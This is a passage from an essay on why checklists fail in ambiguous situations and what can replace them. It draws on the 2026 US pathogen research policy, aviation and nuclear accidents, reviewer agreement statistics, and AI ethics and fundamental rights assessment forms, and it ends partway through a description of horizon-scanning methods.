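The 2026 policy gives up much of this, as the bacterium for wheat fields from earlier sections illustrates. It is a microbe, and it could harm fish by feeding algae in rivers. A scientist who made it survive longer in soil might be increasing its "stability", one of the seven outcomes. The policy would then cover the work only if dead fish, or organic growers' lost sales, amounted to significant negative consequences for society. The policy's examples of such consequences include overwhelmed hospitals but also trade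 losses in an important farm product, and its drafters mention fishing and tourism. Under the 2012 rules, the same scientist would have seen that the bacterium was not among the fifteen listed names and continued the work.

ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, argues that the new policy is clearer because it replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single standard. That is true of the paperwork but less convincing for the decision itself. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying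 Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

The penalties could plausibly discourage research. A scientist who wrongly answers "no" risks years without federal money, and one who answers "yes" faces extra paperwork, a wait of about three months and possibly a refusal, so the safest course is to study something else. If many scientists do so, the government will lose useful research that no reviewer rejected, and the loss will be very hard to measure.

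Supporters of a broad standard can point to gaps in the narrow ones. The 2012 list omitted horsepox and also the SARS virus, which had already killed people. Every such list reflects the threats its drafters had in mind, and researchers who work just outside it are still following the rules. But a list can also restrict work before anyone has done it. The 2026 policy bans funding for the creation of "mirror" organisms, which nobody has made yet. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists had warned that such organisms might threaten all life on Earth, although they disagree about whether a ban is premature.

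Another gap is deliberate. The policy does not prohibit designing a dangerous organism entirely on a computer unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the organism. A group of officials will monitor research that combines biology with artificial intelligence, but the policy does not specify what finding would lead them to change the rule.

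The policy's own audits may provide better evidence of how reviewers apply the criteria. The national board is allowed to check up to a quarter of all "no" answers each year, and the White House science office is allowed to compare how different agencies handle similar studies, but neither is required to. If the board published how often it overturned a "no", universities could see where scientists were misreading the definitions. However, an audit of "no" answers would not reveal research wrongly judged to meet the definitions, and the paused tuberculosis projects suggest that officials make that mistake too.

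## Why checklists fail in ambiguous situations, and what can take their place

A checklist can lead to a wrong or arbitrary answer for four reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The hazard may be missing from the list, as horsepox was from the American list of dangerous agents. An item may be so vague that two careful people answer it differently. The evidence may support either answer. Finally, the people affected may disagree about what counts as harm.

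### A hazard that is not on the list

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, flew into a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York. Each engine sucked in at least two birds weighing around eight pounds each, and the aircraft lost almost all its thrust. The captain took the controls and asked the first officer for the checklist for failure of both engines.

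Airbus had designed that checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft do most of their flying and a crew has time to work through three pages. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter from the US accident investigators, Airbus had not considered a version for low altitude. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that no pilot could have restarted. The recommended restart speed was 300 knots, which the crew could have reached only by diving, and they were too low to dive. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains that they completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part and none in the other two parts, which included the steps for landing on water. The airline also had a separate checklist for landing on water, but it was designed for a plane with one engine still running.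 About three and a half minutes after the geese struck, the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

One of the captain's most useful actions was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, before the first officer began the checklist. The checklist called for this, but at a step the crew never reached. Investigators concluded, in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), that starting the unit improved the outcome because it kept the aircraft's electronic stall protection working.

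The investigators did not blame the pilots for using the checklist, which was the most applicable one in their handbook. They recommended that manufacturers write one for low altitude, and they thought training for such a failure would exercise pilots' critical thinking. Adding the missing item is an obvious repair after an accident, but every addition makes a checklist longer. In 2005 Airbus had moved the steps for landing on water into the engine checklist so pilots would not have to switch lists, which helped make it too long for flight 1549. Swissair flight 111 crashed in 1998 about twenty minutes after its crew detected a fire, and their checklist would have taken twenty to thirty minutes to complete.

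The NTSB also described a simpler fix, which a NASA representative had proposed at its hearing. Designers can add "gates" to a checklist, such as an instruction to skip to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. A gate prompts pilots to check whether they are on the right page. A ministry could likewise put a line at the top of its permit form that sends any organism able to reproduce outdoors to a separate review. But designers can write a gate only for a condition they can name, and a general question about whether anything in the case is unusual is too vague to serve as one.

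### An item too vague to answer

Suppose a funding agency asks two reviewers to judge, for each of 100 research projects, whether someone could use the results to do serious harm. Their answers look like this.

| | Second reviewer says yes | Second reviewer says no |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer says yes** | 10 | 10 |
| **First reviewer says no** | 10 | 70 |

The reviewers agree on 80 projects out of 100, which sounds respectable. But each of them says "no" to 80% of the projects, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. They would both say "yes" to 4% of projects (0.2 × 0.2) and "no" to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, shows how far they got from that level towards perfect agreement:

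kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If one reviewer flags a scientist's project, the chance that the other would flag it too is only one in two.

Kappa falls when one of the answers is rare, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. If the same two people had agreed on 40 "yes" and 40 "no" and disagreed on the other 20, with each saying "yes" to 10 of those, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. A low kappa on a rare danger is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are careless. It may be more informative to look only at the 30 projects that at least one reviewer flagged, 10 of which both flagged.

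The agency could define "serious harm" and give the reviewers worked examples. If the reviewers then agree, the wording was the problem. If they read the words the same way but still disagree, they differ over the evidence or in what they value. Drafters sometimes choose a vague phrase because they could not agree on a precise one, which leaves whoever fills in the form to settle the disagreement.

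A question can also be easy to answer but reveal little. Madaio and colleagues observe that most AI ethics checklists use yes-or-no questions, which make complicated decisions look like simple compliance. One such question is whether a company has a process to "classify and assess potential risks", which a company can truthfully answer yes to even if its process is bad.

### Evidence that supports two readings

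On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to let off pressure, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve, and feared the system was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor core was left without water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

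The plant's emergency procedures were organised by cause, so operators had to know what was wrong before they could choose the right one. Ronald Eytchison, a member of the commission's staff, examined 15 of the plant's 70 procedures and judged four inadequate (*Technical Assessment of Operating, Abnormal, and Emergency Procedures*, 1979). The one for pressuriser failures listed symptoms that were incomplete, misleading or wrong. The one for a loss of coolant could leave an operator unsure which section applied. A third told operators to keep the pressuriser level below 385 inches and made no exception for emergencies, so an operator who cut back the pumps could believe he was following the rules.

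The operators could have corrected the mistake by using other instruments, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant. That plant was running at only 9% power, and its operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in a memo that at full power the core might well have lost its water. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do in such a case. The evidence was therefore more ambiguous to the people in the control room than to a few people elsewhere.

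A test result can leave the answer open even when everyone reads it correctly. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 80 on a test for some dangerous property, and a product scores 78. The test has a standard error of 4, so repeated scores for the same product would typically vary by about four points around its true value. The inspector ticks "not crossed" on the form, although the true value may be above 80.

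If the inspector had no reason before the test to expect one true value more than another (a "flat prior"), the probabilities of the possible true values now form a bell curve centred on the score of 78. The limit is half a standard error above the score, and 31% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The product therefore has a 31% chance of being over the limit, even though it received a tick.

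To keep that chance to 5%, a regulator has to act at a lower score. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre, so the regulator should act at 80 − (1.645 × 4), or about 73.4. But a product whose true value is 70, well under the limit, would then trigger action about one time in five. With a standard error of 2, the regulator could wait until 76.7, and such a product would almost never trigger action. However, halving the error usually takes about four times as many measurements.

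The estimated chance also depends on the flat prior. If the inspector knew that similar products had true values averaging 60, with a standard deviation of 10, the same score of 78 would imply a chance of about 11%. Two honest inspectors could therefore report different chances from the same test, and a form with a single box would record neither figure. AI developers have the same difficulty with their own tests, and Anthropic has called it a "zone of ambiguity".

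### Disagreement about what counts as harm

The neighbours disagree about what counts as harm from the engineered soil bacterium, so better measurement would not settle their quarrel. A precise definition would make the form easier to complete, but it would also decide the dispute before anyone opened the application. Defining harm as "a loss of yield" would favour the company, while defining it as "the presence of the bacterium on land whose owner has not agreed to it" would favour the organic grower. Either choice may be right, but it is a political decision, and the ministry would have made it in the wording of a form that few people read. Madaio and colleagues make a similar point about fairness in AI, which they call "essentially contested", meaning that people disagree about the concept itself. There may therefore be no agreed technical steps to turn into yes-or-no questions.

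### Procedures that begin with symptoms

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to have plants rewrite their emergency procedures. The NRC's *Task HF4* describes the aim as letting operators control an upset "without first having to diagnose" its cause. Under the new approach, operators watch a few vital functions, such as core cooling, and respond to the readings. Such a procedure would have given the Three Mile Island crew reason to keep pumping water for as long as the core needed it, wherever the leak was.

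This removes one difficult judgement but leaves others. Different accidents can produce similar symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early assessment of the reform, raised the concern that operators focusing on a few functions might still reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond badly.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested how much judgement operators still needed when they had procedures to follow. Up to eleven crews from each of two plants faced two kinds of emergency in training simulators, which gave 38 cases. In one, coolant leaked into a neighbouring system, and in one version of this emergency crews could not always reach the relevant procedure by following their instructions. Some crews noticed they were going round in a loop and found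 another way through. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of carrying heat away while a relief valve was leaking. The procedures did not help crews find the leak, but most found it anyway. In every scenario, though, at least one crew, or about a tenth, had trouble identifying the source of the problem and dealing with it.

Officials could apply this idea to a new technology. The licence for the bacterium might require farmers to stop spreading it whenever oxygen in the river falls below a set level, even if no one has proved that the bacterium was responsible. Farmers would sometimes have to stop when a sewage leak had caused the drop. The method also works only if a symptom appears while people can still act, and some harms have no such early symptom.

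### Items that require a discussion

The ministry could also follow the structural engineers and use its list to start a conversation. It now asks on its form whether the company has notified the neighbours. It could instead ask the company to meet them and record their objections and its replies. The organic grower could then raise the lost premium even if no official had thought of it.

Meetings take time, and the most senior or best-paid person may dominate them. A company can also hold one merely to satisfy the requirement. Because there is so little evidence from structural engineering, the case for lists that require meetings rests largely on how poorly the alternatives suit ambiguous situations.

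Someone also has to adapt a general checklist to each case. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 people who work on AI, from seven organisations, how they would adapt a fairness checklist. They found that adapting it could help a team develop a shared language, but that it was extra work that colleagues and employers undervalued. Skipping this work is also risky. They cite a team that took a form it had filled in for one dataset and reused it to describe another that seemed similar. The original form lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the new data, and the team left them out again.

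### Broad standards in place of exact rules

Lawmakers can also replace an exact question with a general standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Under the first, a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what is too fast and a court only has to establish how fast the driver was going, while the second, a standard, leaves both questions for the court to decide afterwards. Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often the situation will arise.

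Suppose officials need 1,000 hours to work out a rule for the safe distance between the bacterium and a river, and then almost no time to check each application against it. Under a standard that only requires a "reasonable" distance, they need 50 hours per application. The rule saves time once there are more than twenty applications. But if the company changes the bacterium after every ten applications and officials must work out the distance again, the rule takes about 1,000 hours for every ten applications, while the standard takes 500. This is a good reason to prefer standards while a technology is changing quickly, and rules once it has settled down.

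Relying on broad standards has two difficulties. First, an official who applies a standard before the first release of an organism may know no more than the person who could have written a rule, whereas a court that judges a driver after a crash has a good deal of evidence. Second, people may not use the discretion they have. In one of the emergencies that Roth and colleagues simulated, the only guidance was a caution that operators could turn on a safety system if conditions "degraded". Using it would counter the effects of a leaking valve but might delay the recovery of normal cooling. Most crews did not recognise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two effects. Most let conditions worsen until the procedures gave an explicit criterion for acting. These crews trained with highly prescriptive procedures, which may be why they waited. An agency that adds one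 broad standard to a long list of exact rules should expect its staff to behave similarly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes it and a regulator examines it. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

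For the bacterium, the company might claim that farmers can use it in two dry counties without killing fish. It would divide the claim into parts, for example that little soil washes into the rivers there and that the bacterium dies within two days in river water, and give evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument, for example by asking whether the company tested water as warm as those rivers are in August, or what happens in a flood. A fixed list might contain neither question, and the company cannot excuse a gap by saying that nobody asked about it. The company can also acknowledge that a test result is doubtful and argue that other safeguards make up for it.

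But whoever writes a safety case usually wants permission to go ahead, and it is easy to collect evidence for a conclusion one has already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Regulators therefore need reviewers with the skill and time to look for what is wrong, but for an emerging technology the best-qualified people often work for the developer. A safety case also cannot settle what "safe enough" means, so the organic grower could accept everything in it about the fish and still object.

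### A precautionary default

Officials can also decide in advance what happens when nobody can answer a checklist item. Under a precautionary default, they treat "we don't know" as "no". This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is usually in the best position to run more tests. It also gives officials a firm rule for evidence near a limit, such as acting at 73.4 instead of 80.

The drawbacks include false alarms and the loss of whatever good the delayed product would have done. Which option is the cautious one can also be unclear. Ordinary fertiliser washes into rivers and feeds algae too, so a ministry that refuses the bacterium may be protecting a practice that already kills fish. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because all of them carry some risk. Three Mile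 Island lends this worry some support. The limit on the water level was itself a precaution, and Eytchison found that the plant's procedures generally emphasised avoiding equipment damage more than keeping the core cooled.

A default is easier to defend when one mistake is much harder to reverse than the other. Officials who refuse a licence this year can grant it next year, but they cannot recall a bacterium that has spread through a river system. When both mistakes would be hard to undo, or when people disagree about which is worse, the default only guards against whichever harm its authors had in mind.

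### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling's proposal most directly addresses disagreement about values. In *Keep it complex*, he asks expert advisers to give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations (plural) and explains which assumptions lead to each (conditional).

Advisers on the bacterium might report that if the minister counts only damage to health and rivers, the trials support a licence for the two dry counties. If the minister also counts the loss of organic status, the trials support a licence only with compensation or a wide strip of unplanted land. If the minister wants to avoid dependence on a single supplier, the licence should wait until there is an alternative. The advisers might add that monitoring the rivers makes sense under all three positions, so the ministry could begin that at once. The minister still has to choose among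 the positions, and can no longer attribute that choice to the science.

Many ministers would rather have a single recommendation, partly because it better shields them from blame. Officials also have limited time, and a report with three answers can lead to no decision at all. A company or campaign group that wants delay could pay for an interpretation of its own. Advisers can limit this by including only positions whose supporters state their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds, though somebody then has to decide which positions qualify. Ministers can pick the answer they like from plural advice, but they can do the same with single recommendations by choosing whom to ask. Plural advice is a poor fit for emergencies, which need one answer, and is unnecessary where nearly everyone agrees on the harm.

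### The case for keeping the list

All these alternatives leave more to people's judgement, so a fair comparison with checklists has to consider how well people actually judge. Their judgement is often inconsistent. The crews in the simulator study faced the same faults with the same instruments, but only some found the leak. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. The reviewers with a kappa of 0.375 might agree even less if the agency replaced their question with a request for an overall opinion.

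People can also override a judgement more easily than a written limit. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints that worried the engineers. One NASA manager objected that the eve of a launch was the wrong time to invent such a rule, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven people on board died.

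A written limit might not have saved the Challenger crew. In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals in the booster joints, and a manager waived it for flight after flight. But he had to waive it each time, so the presidential commission that investigated the disaster could trace the waivers to him.

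## Checklists for teams that build AI systems

AI developers adopted checklists because ethical principles were too abstract to guide their work. Madaio and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of AI principles, most of which included the same few ideas, such as fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. An engineer who reads that a system should be fair still does not know what to change in it. Two engineers may also understand "fair" differently, and neither will notice as long as the principle stays abstract.

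Organisations therefore began to turn principles into questions. "Be fair" might become "which groups does the system serve less well, and how do you know?" *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 assessment frameworks, nine of them from government agencies. Eleven stated the principles behind them, but only five arranged their questions by principle. Arranging questions this way makes it easy to check that no principle has been missed. However, teams work in stages, such as collecting data, testing and launching, so they have to work out for themselves when to answer each question.

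### Three official questionnaires

The best-known European list is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group set up by the European Commission completed in July 2020. Developers use it voluntarily to assess their own systems. One item concerns whether users might rely on the system too much, and whether the developers have procedures to prevent this. A company building a system that picks out benefit claims for a welfare office to investigate might answer that caseworkers could trust the system too much, and that it will train them to check the results. The company doesn't have to show anyone its answer, and nobody checks whether the training works.

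Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to set requirements for automated decision systems. Departments have had to assess these systems since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The current form, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 62 points, or 80%, for mitigation, it takes 15% off the risk score. The final score, as a share of 169, determines the system's impact level, which sets requirements such as how much human involvement a decision needs and how many experts must review the project.

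| Impact level | Share of the maximum score | Experts who must review the project |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two |

If the welfare office's system scores 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, it is at Level II. An independent expert must review it, and the office must publish the review or a plain summary before it starts using the system. But if the office has 62 points for mitigation, the risk score drops to 40.8, or 24%, which puts the system at Level I, where no review is needed. With 61 points for mitigation, there would be no deduction and the review would still be required.

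Adding up points can also produce odd results. The questions about impact, which cover people's rights, health and income and whether a decision can be reversed, are worth at most 52 points, and the questions about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would score 31% and land at Level II. A real system with such grave effects would probably get points elsewhere too. Still, the weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters, and few of the people a system affects will ever look at them.

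Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for questions about risk, because not knowing makes the system look safer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) partly corrects for this by having reviewers check the answers first and go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But reviewers only see projects at Level II or above, so they will not catch wrong answers that have put a project at Level I.

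Outsiders might, because departments must publish their final assessments. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage a workload of claims records 30 risk points and Level I, with no peer review or public notice required. Departments fill in the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so that the final version describes the system they built. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* described an early version of the form with about 60 questions, including who had collected the training data. A later version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 85, and the current one has 106. A long form is less dangerous here than in a cockpit, where pilots may have to complete a checklist while taxiing, but it still gives people a reason to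 hurry.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems, rather than those that build them, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most high-risk uses, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe the specific harms that the system could do to each group it is likely to affect. A welfare office, for example, might write that people with irregular earnings are more likely to be flagged by mistake and could go weeks without money. It would also have to describe who will oversee the system and how claimants can complain, then send the completed form to the authority that supervises the market.

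Nobody has had to carry out this assessment yet. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for the duty, but the EU has since postponed it to 2 December 2027. Even before the postponement, CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, thought the duty too limited in scope and too light on procedural safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments on a draft form until 15 January 2027. The Commission is also recruiting organisations to try the draft on their own systems. Everyone under the duty will have to use the final form.

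*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for researchers who apply for EU funding, though it is advice and not official guidance. Applicants rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). In October, the Catalan data protection authority released free software that also rates each right separately (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

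Rating each right separately avoids the main weakness of the Canadian sum. If a system seriously threatens one right and barely affects nine others, an average would look mild, but ten separate ratings would still show the serious threat. However, separate ratings do not produce a decision. Someone still has to judge whether one serious threat is enough to stop the project, whereas Canada's form specifies in advance what each total requires.

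### What practitioners wanted and feared

Few early AI checklists had involved the people who would use them. Madaio and colleagues (2020) wrote a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers. The researchers first interviewed 14 people, showing them a surgical checklist as an example, and meanwhile drafted their list from existing ones. In eight workshops, 19 people then stuck notes on the draft where they wanted changes, and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the list and took it to 21 people in another 19 workshops, along with storyboards of good and bad ways a company might use it.

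Most of the companies dealt with fairness haphazardly. An engineer might spot a problem and mention it to a nearby colleague. The work depended on a few committed people, who worried that slowing down colleagues under pressure to release products would hurt their own careers. One called themselves "the annoying squeaky wheel" and said there was no checkpoint at which anyone was supposed to object.

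Many participants liked the idea of a checklist because they were afraid of missing something important and did not know what to ask. Several wanted an equivalent of the "big red button" in software security, which anyone could press without being labelled a troublemaker. They wanted the questions to come up in meetings they already held, with worked examples of good answers. They also wanted support from senior leaders. One manager imagined giving a vice-president a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness.

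That last wish is in tension with what other participants feared. One said that an item based on meeting some number becomes easy to game. Another recalled people ticking off security checklists and wrongly believing that their software was now safe. A third worried that a highly procedural process would produce a highly procedural idea of fairness. Because managers pay attention to numbers and reward people for producing good ones, quarterly ratings could both get fairness work into the budget and encourage teams to look fair on paper.

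The *AI Fairness Checklist* follows a product through six stages, from the first idea to its use after launch, and suggests existing occasions for working through each one, such as design reviews and go/no-go discussions. At the first stage, the team considers whether the system should exist and who will gain or lose power through it. In twelve places, a team that cannot fix a harm should write down why and "consider aborting development". But the checklist leaves out numerical thresholds and does not specify any harm that would oblige a team to stop, so a team can follow it and still continue despite harms it cannot fix.

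Participants expected two kinds of checklist items to be particularly hard. One was consulting the people a system affects. Developers of a system to predict crime might interview the police officers who will use it but not the residents of the areas they patrol. Even teams that had consulted the people affected were unsure how much weight to give their views relative to those of paying customers. The other was monitoring fairness after launch. Teams often tracked speed, revenue and the number of users, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it before launch.

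### How a tick can hide a choice

A lending model illustrates the trouble with yes-or-no questions about fairness. Suppose a bank's checklist includes the question, "Have you checked that the model treats both groups of applicants fairly?" Each group has 100 people, of whom 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan.

One team decides that a fair model approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. With perfect predictions, the bank approves 60 of the 100 people in the first group and 30 of the 100 in the second. Another team decides that a fair model approves the same share of each group, say 45%. Even with perfect predictions, the bank then turns down 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lends to 15 in the second who will default. The first team can object that the second model is unfair to the 15 people refused and harms those left with debts they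 cannot pay. The second team can reply that the gap in repayment may come from past discrimination, which the first model carries forward.

Both teams can honestly answer yes. The tick shows that someone checked, but not which idea of fairness the team chose or whom it disadvantages. A junior engineer may have made that choice by accepting the default setting in a software package.

Madaio and colleagues instead have teams define their own fairness criteria and write down the assumptions and trade-offs behind them. A manager, a regulator or a rejected applicant can then disagree with something specific. But open questions take longer to answer, and it is hard to compare different teams' answers or to tell when an item is finished.

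### Adapting the list to a real project

The researchers meant the 2020 checklist as a starting point for teams to adapt. Three of the 13 practitioners in the 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues had already used it.

Adapting the list involved adding and reorganizing items as well as choosing which to keep. A team building a medical system had to add the rules on patient privacy. Others wanted to regroup the items by theme or fit them into their planning software, which was built for tasks that a team finishes once and then closes. Teams also had to turn the broader questions into tasks. One participant loved the question about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" The same participant favored adding fairness to existing reviews, such as those for privacy, because colleagues were tired of reviews. That saves effort, but Madaio and colleagues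 warn that teams can then end up considering only the fairness issues that a privacy review happens to cover.

Participants mostly expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist, with help from data scientists, because those managers already handled legal compliance. They were much less sure who should decide that an item was complete, or that the results were bad enough to stop a project. Some wanted an adviser with the training and authority to approve the work, but most did not think their organisation had anyone suitable. One participant feared that a compliance officer would turn the checklist into busywork, and preferred to give data scientists arguments they could take to the people in charge. Both concerns are reasonable, because data scientists without authority can be overruled every time, even with good arguments, and an approver who missed the discussions may see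 only a completed form.

Arguing over the list had some benefits. One participant's team discussed early on whether to use race and gender in a model. They concluded that it depended on the goal, and that a model for measuring unequal effects needed both. When the question came up again, they could refer to that conversation instead of starting over. Another participant thought the completed document mattered less than the awareness people gained from filling it in a few times. If that is right, a company that buys a ready-adapted list, or gives the job to one person, loses much of the value.

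Both studies record what practitioners said about their work and what they hoped or feared a checklist would do, but neither measured whether a checklist prevented harm. The participants were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and, in 2024, through message boards about AI fairness. The surgical studies could compare deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. A comparable study of AI would need to count unfair outcomes, and people disagree about which outcomes are unfair.

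### Ethics washing and the case for a list

*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, covers AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. It draws on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Many of those working with such systems did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Suppliers usually thought of privacy and discrimination but often overlooked other rights. For example, companies selling software to test children's reading often failed to consider how the software might affect the right to education.

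FRA also found that the remedies were piecemeal and that nobody had shown they worked. Many suppliers relied on a person to oversee the system, though that person may trust its output too much or miss its mistakes. The ALTAI item on over-reliance covers this problem, but the welfare office's supplier could answer that item by promising human oversight. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the report also found self-assessments often insufficient, because people lack knowledge or may do only the minimum. FRA wants independent bodies with enough money and expertise to check these assessments. FRA's evidence, like that of the two checklist studies, comes from interviews, so it can show that practice is weak but not how much harm results.

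Findings like these support the charge of "ethics washing", which means professing a commitment to ethics without acting on it. A checklist suits this purpose because it takes little effort, looks thorough, and gives a company something to show a journalist or a regulator. Language models can now write plausible answers to a long questionnaire in minutes, so a completed form is weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone thought about the questions.

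The practitioners in the 2020 study give the best reply. An engineer who raises a problem without a checklist is seen as a nuisance who is delaying the launch. A checklist makes raising it a step that the company has officially adopted, so a colleague who wants to skip it has to explain why. Research that Madaio and colleagues cite found something similar in operating theatres, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after surgical checklists arrived, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

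A company may adopt a checklist for show, and an employee may still use it to force a discussion the company did not want. Whether the employee succeeds depends mostly on management. One participant in the 2020 study recalled a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics, and called this "magic" because someone in authority had finally said it. But the participant had no power to enforce anything in an organisation of a thousand people, and could only write a list of questions and hope managers would make people use it. A participant in the 2024 study said the list was useful for people who engage in good faith, but did not know how to get a company to do so.

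Outsiders could learn more by asking a company how often its checklist has delayed, changed or stopped a product than by reading the checklist. One participant in 2020 said that for a while, teams released products even when accessibility checks, which test whether people with disabilities can use a product, had found problems. Later, the teams delayed the release until they had fixed the problems.

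## Horizon scanning and pooled expert judgement

A checklist covers only the dangers its writers already have in mind. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, is one way to find others. The conservation scientist Bill Sutherland took it up after his field missed a large problem, the environmental harm caused by biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote them, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the possible harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland suspected that they could have foreseen it if anyone had been looking, so in 2009 he and his colleagues ran the first global conservation scan, which they have repeated every year since.

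### From 83 candidates to 20

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) describe each stage of the method in a later scan, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, and they also published the score sheets.

For the 2020 scan, six organisers recruited 38 participants from six continents, with backgrounds including plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity. They asked each participant for two to five issues that were new, plausible and likely to have a large impact. The issues had to be of similar breadth, because a broad topic contains many smaller ones and tends to outscore them. For an earlier scan, published as *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) told participants that "dual-use research" was too broad, a single symposium on a research moratorium was too narrow, and the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments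 was about right. After merging duplicates, the 2020 organisers had 83 candidates.

Participants then scored every candidate privately from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people give high marks to everything, so the organisers converted each mark into a z-score:

z = (mark − that person's average mark) ÷ that person's standard deviation

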